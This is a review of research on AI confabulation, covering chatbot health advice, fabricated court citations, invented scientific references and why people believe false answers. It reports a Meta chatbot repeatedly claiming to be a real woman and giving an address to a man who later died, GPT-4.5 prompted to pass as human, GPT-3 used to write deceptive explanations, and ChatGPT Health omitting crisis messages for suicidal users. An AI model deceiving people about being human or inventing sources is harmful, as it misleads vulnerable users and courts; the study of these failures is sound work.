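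| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as too low a level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| A patient's | Free text | 50.0% |
| A patient's | One letter | 20.8% |

When cases were described in the patient's wording, all the free-text answers that counted as failures scored C, the level for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get help the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, her ketones were high, but the language models that graded them had to reduce such a plan to a single letter. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers did not think the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

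This is a convincing argument against quoting 52 percent as a failure rate, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they concede that the format may have changed what the models recommended as well as how the graders scored it. To follow the conditional advice, the patient also has to own a ketone meter, use it correctly and remember which result means going to hospital. The Oxford participants often failed to use the helpful part of a much simpler answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment in the field is one in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies.

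### General health advice

Most health questions aren't emergencies, and several studies have tested chatbots on general ones. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30 percent of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or harm. The chatbots refused to answer only twice.

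The figure of one in five is weak evidence about ordinary use today. Tiller's team chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote the questions to push the models towards bad advice, which they admit may have overstated the problem. Some questions also carried little risk of injury, such as whether women would ever beat men in an elite marathon. The models were already old. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2.

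Newer models do better in more ordinary tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for 150 answers from each model to patients' questions about breathing problems.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
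| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

All three models made more major safety errors than major factual errors, so some answers were unsafe without being badly wrong about the facts. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites an earlier study of patients' questions in which 13 percent of GPT-4o's answers were unsafe. The questions and raters differed, so the drop from 13 to 3.3 percent only suggests an improvement.

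Two smaller tests found no harmful advice. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, none of 100 answers contradicted medical guidelines, but two of the five chatbots, Kimi and Gemini, left out more key information than the others.

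### Omissions in a crisis

Omissions matter most when somebody is in danger and doesn't ask for the help they need. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 on 2,075 messages about mental health. GPT-4o wrote each message from a chosen combination of user, topic, situation and tone, and some of the situations came from online support forums. Three people marked each answer for false clinical content and for missing guidance that the user could reasonably have expected.

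The model confabulated in 6.5 percent of its answers and left out something important in 13.2 percent. Omissions were more common than confabulations in nine of the ten topics and equally common in the tenth, social and relationship problems. Among answers to messages about crisis and suicide, 36.2 percent had an omission and 4.3 percent had a confabulation. A developer who counted only confabulations would conclude that the model handled these messages better than average.

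The high figure is partly due to a strict standard, which counted failing to mention a crisis line as an omission even if the user had not asked for one. That standard seems right for a person at risk of suicide. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM, which used doctors' questions, were also omissions. Llama 3.3 is an old model, but ChatGPT Health had a similar weakness in January 2026. In three of the triage study's scenarios, the user had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. A crisis message appeared in only 16 of 96 conversations, all about the same scenario, and never when the researchers added normal medical data such as laboratory results.

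Ni and colleagues found that the messages the chatbot failed on had longer and more complicated descriptions of the situation than otherwise similar messages, while the user's background made no detectable difference. People in distress may well write such descriptions.

### Medical chatbots in OpenAI's store

Someone looking for a more reliable source might choose a chatbot presented as medical. OpenAI's store lets almost anyone publish a customised version of ChatGPT with its own name, instructions and tools. In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood found 6,233 medical versions there, 690 of them published by a single author (*Do No Harm?*, 2026). About 91 percent of the 6,233 had no user ratings.

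The researchers tested 1,500 of these chatbots, including the 1,000 most used, by asking each one a medical exam question five times. A language model scored the answers for factual accuracy, and between 25 and 30 percent of the chatbots fell below the researchers' cut-off. Performance on an exam question is weak evidence of how a chatbot handles a patient's own description. Popularity and reviews were almost completely unrelated to accuracy, so patients can't use them to choose a good chatbot. This is presumably because the people leaving reviews can't check the answers either.

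### What people would do otherwise

These results are less alarming because not everyone who asked a chatbot could have asked a doctor instead. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five people who used AI for health gave the cost of care or difficulty getting it as a major reason. Healthcare Dive reports that about 7 in 10 health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, so most users could not have called their doctor at the time. That share is unsurprising, since a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76 percent of the week. Flashman writes in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that patients also now use AI where they once used Google, including to prepare for appointments.

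AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* also lists preparing for an appointment as a helpful low-stakes use, along with explaining medical jargon and summarising test results. In these cases, a doctor will often see the patient before anything important depends on the answer.

Human advice isn't always better than a chatbot's. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from experts and from chatbots, including ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Raters marked 17 percent of the experts' answers and 5 percent of the chatbots' answers as incorrect, and about 10 and 3 percent respectively as potentially harmful or misleading. The comparison somewhat favours chatbots, because raters could mark an answer incorrect for leaving out key information, and busy experts tend to write briefly. The study also didn't measure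 whether patients understood the answers or recovered better.

The Oxford experiment is the only one of these studies to compare people's decisions with and without a chatbot. It found no benefit for people who would otherwise search the web. Every group had some source of information, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing, though it may well be for someone with no other source of advice.

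Better models will help only if users can use the answers. In the Oxford conversations, users left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. If that proportion stayed the same, even with a model that mentioned a relevant condition every time, users would name one only about 50 percent of the time, hardly better than the roughly 47 percent for people who used a search engine and the NHS website.

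## What do fabricated citations in courts, research and official reports show?

An invented court case is much easier to expose than bad advice from a chatbot, which a patient may follow without ever learning that it was bad. A citation gives the names of the parties, a year and usually a volume and page, so anyone with the right database can check whether the case exists. The opposing lawyer has a reason to check because he or she wants to discredit the argument, and the judge needs to know what the law is before ruling. Fabricated citations are therefore probably the best-recorded confabulations, though the records contain only the ones that somebody caught.

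The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris maintains, the lawyers stood by the decisions when the court questioned them, and submitted supposed copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, partly because of the original error and partly because they had defended it.

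### How often legal tools get it wrong

In a 2024 study cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026), Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates of 58 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for Llama 2. Both models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Legal publishers responded with research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these tools in *Hallucination-Free*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucination, but that they still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. These percentages cover incorrect or misleading answers generally, which can include misreporting a real judgment as well as citing an invented case.

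In the most recent series of measurements, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts requesting legal documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. They then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a different case.

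| Model | Citations hallucinated | Chance of at least one in a 20-citation brief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so it overstates the risk if they cluster. Even so, a fabrication rate that seems tolerable for a single citation can mean that most long briefs contain at least one fabricated citation.

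It is not clear why the rate rose again after 2024. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and newer models cite more obscure ones, which appear less often in training text. But GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of all and invented the fewest, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation. The series stops at GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's later models make fewer factual errors in the company's own tests, so 6.57 percent may well be too high for the models people use now.

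### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were an issue in court. It held 1,352 cases in late April 2026 and 1,455 on 17 May. By 10 October it held 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total in late November as 2,334.

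The running total can only go up, but the number of new cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions must therefore be decisions from earlier quarters that Charlotin had not yet found.

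An entry in the database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations by the other side, although he makes a few exceptions where a court discussed AI use without confirming it. Several things have to happen before an invented citation adds one to the count:

cases counted = AI-assisted filings × share with an error the filer missed × share the court caught and wrote about × share of those decisions that Charlotin found

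Suppose that in one year people submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings and 2 percent contain an invented citation. Courts discuss a tenth of those faulty filings in their decisions, and Charlotin finds every decision, so he counts 200 cases. The next year the models improve and only 1 percent of filings contain an invented citation, but people submit 300,000 filings, and courts, now alert to the problem, discuss 15 percent of the faulty ones. Charlotin counts 450 cases, more than twice as many as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

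A falling count is hard to interpret for the same reason. The count would fall if models improved, but also if filers took more care, judges stopped bothering to mention fake cases in their decisions, or errors shifted towards kinds that courts miss. Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but his data aren't enough to distinguish it from the others.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions for language indicating that a cited case could not be found. He counted seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. These 111 decisions mention at least 211 non-existent cases, but 54 of the decisions do not identify the specific fakes, so the true number is probably higher. Macintosh Zheng is developing a citation checker, which gives him some interest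 in the problem looking serious, but he is open about his method and calls the count a minimum.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of British cases. He reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it reached 100 entries on 28 October, up from 76 in early September, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026).

| Tracker | Latest count | Share involving people without a lawyer | What gets in |
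|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, worldwide | 2,334 (November 2026) | Most | Decisions that find or imply reliance on hallucinated material |
| Macintosh Zheng, Canada | 111 (March 2026) | 78% | Decisions that flag a non-existent case, whether or not AI produced it |
| Lee, UK | 100 (October 2026) | 64% | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations |

These differences in what gets included are too large to allow comparisons between countries. Charlotin says his American coverage is especially good because court records there are easier to get. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in published judgments from 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Its list includes an incident that involved no fabricated citation, in which a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot draft a victim's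 statement and asked for one that would make the judge weep.

*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report from November that a senior Crown prosecutor in Britain had cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, a lawyer can put a confabulation before a court without opening a chatbot, and a rule requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI might not catch it.

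### Who gets caught, and what happens to them

Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Nadia Hicks (2026) also reports this in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In Lee's tracker, lawyers account for 18 percent of entries, and another 18 percent are mixed or unclear.

People without lawyers don't necessarily make this mistake more often per filing. Lou and Shin cite research that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year have at least one self-represented party, compared with 27 percent of federal civil cases. Lee warns against using his percentages to compare the groups. Still, people without lawyers are poorly equipped to catch a fake citation. They often can't afford a commercial legal database, and Macintosh Zheng points out that someone who doesn't know that AI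 invents cases will certify in good faith that every case is authentic.

Courts tend to treat lawyers and people without lawyers differently. Lawyers face fines, orders to pay the other side's costs and referral to the bar. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 to opposing counsel. People without lawyers often get a warning first. Thomson Reuters describes a case in which the court offered a self-represented defendant the chance to correct her filing and ruled against her only after she denied that AI had written the citations. In an Australian appeal from 2023, the court dismissed the case and imposed no penalty.

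When a court catches a fabricated citation, most of the harm falls on the person who filed it, although the other side and the court lose time. One that nobody catches could affect the ruling. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions that the documented cases now include judges' own orders, where the usual check, a judge reading a party's argument, has already failed.

### From a count to a rate

The legal software company Clio, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI, so the rate among cases that did could be much higher. It would be about one in 14,000 if a third of them involved AI drafting, and about one in 420 if only 1 percent did. The count of 955 is also too low, because it leaves out every fake that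 the court missed or did not mention.

Researchers at Stanford have tried to estimate how many lawsuits are drafted with AI, a figure needed to work out how often such filings contain fabricated citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how they calibrated AI-detection software using filings from Charlotin's database that had almost certainly been written with a model. They estimated what share of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, looked more like those filings than like documents from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that the result excludes debt collection cases and that San Francisco had a similar share.

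The estimate shows that AI drafting is now common, but we can't divide Charlotin's count by it to get a rate, because the estimate covers only four state courts and complaints generally cite fewer cases than later briefs. Detection is also unreliable, as one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on its settings.

### Real cases that don't say what the brief claims

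A court that finds fewer invented cases may still be reading many false claims about the law. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026).

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch because a database search will find it, and a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania defamation suit in which the defendant's attorney cited a real state decision on what a plaintiff must prove, but the decision does not address that question.

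They also tested whether AI could check citations. They planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and gave several models a legal database and web search. All but the smallest model found more than 80 percent of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found more than 80 percent of the altered quotations and misdescribed rulings, but weaker models found only about half. None of the models reliably found wrong page references, partly because the page numbers of many cases are available only in commercial databases.

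GPT-5 was thorough, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, was right about 76 percent of its flags but found only 63 percent of the errors. The free database also lacks many genuine cases. Of 132 real citations missing from it, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds as fake, so a clerk who relied on such a tool would accuse some honest lawyers.

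### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers have reviewers but no opposing counsel to check their citations. In a small survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7 percent of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Some researchers are tempted to use a chatbot's references, but chatbots still invent them. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* tested several tools, and all except OpenEvidence, a medical product, returned some fake citations.

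Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how many fabricated citations reach the literature, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a library of mostly biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three preprint servers that host papers before journals publish them. They first searched for each title in two large research catalogues and found 95.1 percent. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and repair garbled titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. A Google Scholar search reduced the number further.

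Zhao and colleagues did not call everything that remained invented, because misprints and obscure sources had left some references unmatched long before ChatGPT. They used the rate before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess:

invented references ≈ all references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before ChatGPT)

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science. This amounted to about 12,700 invented references that month. If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932.

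The method's main strength is the subtraction, which cancels out any error the software makes at a constant rate. The total is given to six digits but is less exact than that, because it extends eight months of data to twelve, and nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10 percent sample and apparently scaled up the result. Language models are the most likely cause of the rise in the unmatched rate after 2022, since papers with more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, though something else could also have raised it.

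In a letter to The Lancet, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues described a search for individual fabricated references in PubMed Central's open-access papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

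The two studies agree on the direction but not on the size. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives Topaz's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013 percent of references, a twentieth of Zhao's figure for the same library a few months earlier. Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, which probably explains part of the gap. Invented papers are less likely than real ones to have an identifier, so the exclusion may have removed many of the fakes. The team also measured how many of its flagged references were truly fake, but not how many fakes it missed. Zhao's figure is probably closer to the true total, while Topaz's study is more useful for identifying particular papers that need correcting.

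Such audits can also greatly overcount fabrications. In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. After a reader questioned the figure, he repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, now puts the rate at 0.14 percent, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. In the first audit, his software had damaged identifiers while reading them and then failed to find them. Of the citations he had first reported as missing, none that he could trace was fabricated.

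In İlter's sample, 11 of the 13 citations that proved to be fabricated were in two papers. Zhao and colleagues, who had far more data, instead found them spread across many papers, with a few in each. İlter's sample is too small to settle which pattern is typical, but his examples show why fabricated citations go unnoticed. Nine of them combined pieces of real publications, and two carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have found a real paper on the right subject.

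Smaller counts with human checking also show a rise. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues found untraceable references in 1.07 percent of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. The rate rose from an average of 0.89 percent in 2020–2024 to 1.61 percent in 2025, though some references were already untraceable before chatbots were common. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

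A sentence with an invented reference may still be true, since the writer may have asked a chatbot for a source only after writing it. But a reader can't tell whether that happened. In one paper that Topaz's team reviewed, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

### How a false reference spreads

Few of these references are removed once they are in circulation. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the published papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

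Official reports can carry invented references into policy. In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again Commission, then replaced it with a corrected version after journalists found that some of the studies it cited did not exist. The errors came to light because the report was prominent enough for journalists to check its references. Zhao and colleagues mention the episode as an example of hallucinated content in government reports. They suspect that such errors are more common there than in science, which is plausible, but they have no data on it.

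Fabricated citations also spread because researchers often copy references from other papers without opening the originals. In Xu's survey, 41.5 percent of authors admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Xu and colleagues also observed citation errors spreading from paper to paper, and Topaz says that other papers are already citing some of the fakes his team found. Each copy makes the reference look better established, as happens when an invented allergy is copied from one medical note to the next.

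Fake cases also appear in genuine court decisions, because a judge who condemns one usually has to name it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Lexis is introducing a notice above such decisions, warning that they contain citations that may be invalid.

Google Scholar has no such warning for most invented papers. It creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. An author who looks up a fake reference may therefore find it listed. Their own audit accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted an invented reference that enough people had copied.

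## How do confabulations come to mislead people?

An author who finds a Google Scholar entry for an invented paper has made some effort to check, but the entry is poor evidence that the paper exists. People also judge a chatbot's answer by indirect signs, such as how sure it sounds, how long it is, whether it gives reasons or sources, and whether it seems to come from someone who understands them. When a person writes the answer, these signs have some connection with knowledge, since few people can write three fluent paragraphs on a subject they know nothing about. But a language model can produce all of these signs as easily for a false answer as for a true one.

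### Confident wording and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 122 Americans questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

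People and models can be compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the wording of the answers did not convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

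Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths, and showed them to another 179 people. The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was clearly lower when the model said "I am not sure". People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

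One possible remedy is to make the model's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which wording and confidence happened to match. People's judgements of the model's answers improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, presumably because knowing that answer C is doubtful doesn't tell them whether to choose A, B or D. The models are old, and the questions were hard enough that the models got between 37 and 50 percent wrong, so people may do better or worse in ordinary use.

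General warnings seem less useful than expressing uncertainty about a particular answer, because they can make people more suspicious without helping them find the wrong answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a 500-person experiment on chatbots and health information. Those who read about the risks rated their trust in the models at 2.73 out of 5, against 3.13 for those who did not. Yet they felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that could be due to chance).

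### Invented reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much more convincing a false verdict becomes when it comes with false reasons. Each of the 1,192 American participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them that the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. For a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", for instance, GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

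A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. False explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The rating scale may also be partly responsible, because someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point but down by three.

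People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly harder to mislead, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a false explanation. However, people believed false headlines less when the reason given did not support the verdict.

The researchers asked GPT-3 for false explanations and kept the best, so the experiment shows what well-made false explanations can do rather than what chatbots usually do. The labels aren't entirely reliable either. In one table of examples, the statement that an aircraft's black box is black is labelled true, and the correct explanation that the box is bright orange is labelled deceptive. That was a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

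Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to ordinary confabulation by using wrong answers that a model, DeepSeek R1, had actually produced. Their participants were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow the entrance-exam problems but not enough to solve them. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had about 25 people. The share of wrong answers they accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

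| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

These figures only weakly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations increase false trust. Most of the extra answers people accepted after seeing such explanations were right. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest, at 47 percent, in the group that saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments for and against the answer looks like the most promising format, but people who saw them were still right only 60 percent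 of the time.

Experts can sometimes make better use of a model's reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists repeated its diagnosis in 30 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25 to 31 percent with a single diagnosis. With the ranked list, they repeated the wrong top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent, although a list looks more cautious than a single answer.

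Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

Citations can mislead experts too, as NIST warned. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a retrieval system's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could change their own. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

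The exceptions are the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already inclined to change their answer may have been more likely to see support. Still, researchers had not planted the system's errors, and the sources were real documents, so checking that a source exists would not have caught the errors.

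### Seeming human

People also judge a statement by who is making it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) examined how well people can tell a model from a person. In each of 1,023 games, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were psychology students and paid online participants. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to pass for human, and some to do so by playing a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

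| System | Persona | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human much more often than they chose the actual human, whereas random guessing would have picked each half of the time. Without the persona, the same model was identified as the machine in most games, so passing for human depended as much on a paragraph of instructions as on the model. Most judges relied on small talk, and questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. The few judges who said something strange or told the system to ignore its instructions did best.

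A small test in Finnish suggests that the result is not limited to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to expose the model.

The judges in these tests knew that they were looking for a machine, but someone chatting on a social network may not be looking for one and may believe a chatbot that says it is human. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes how Thongbue Wongbandue exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had created. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell on the way, and died after three days on life support.

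Reuters (2025) reported that Meta declined to explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people. Meta did say that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity with whom it had developed an earlier version of the character. The case shows how a single false statement can change the meaning of all the others, because an invented address is harmless until someone believes that a person lives there. One case cannot show how often people believe chatbots that claim to be real people.

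### Planted errors and automation bias

Professionals know more than most chatbot users, but they also get used to relying on a tool. Automation bias can lead them to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Studies usually test for this bias by giving some people advice with deliberate errors and others correct advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

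The physicians with the flawed advice named the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. Assuming the errors didn't affect the three cases without them, physicians with the flawed advice were still right in about 62 percent of the three flawed cases, which is roughly 29 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases than the others made. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helped, only that it was not enough to prevent this drop in accuracy.

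Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The product was not a language model, and the radiologists deferred to its suggestions even though it gave no reasons for them.

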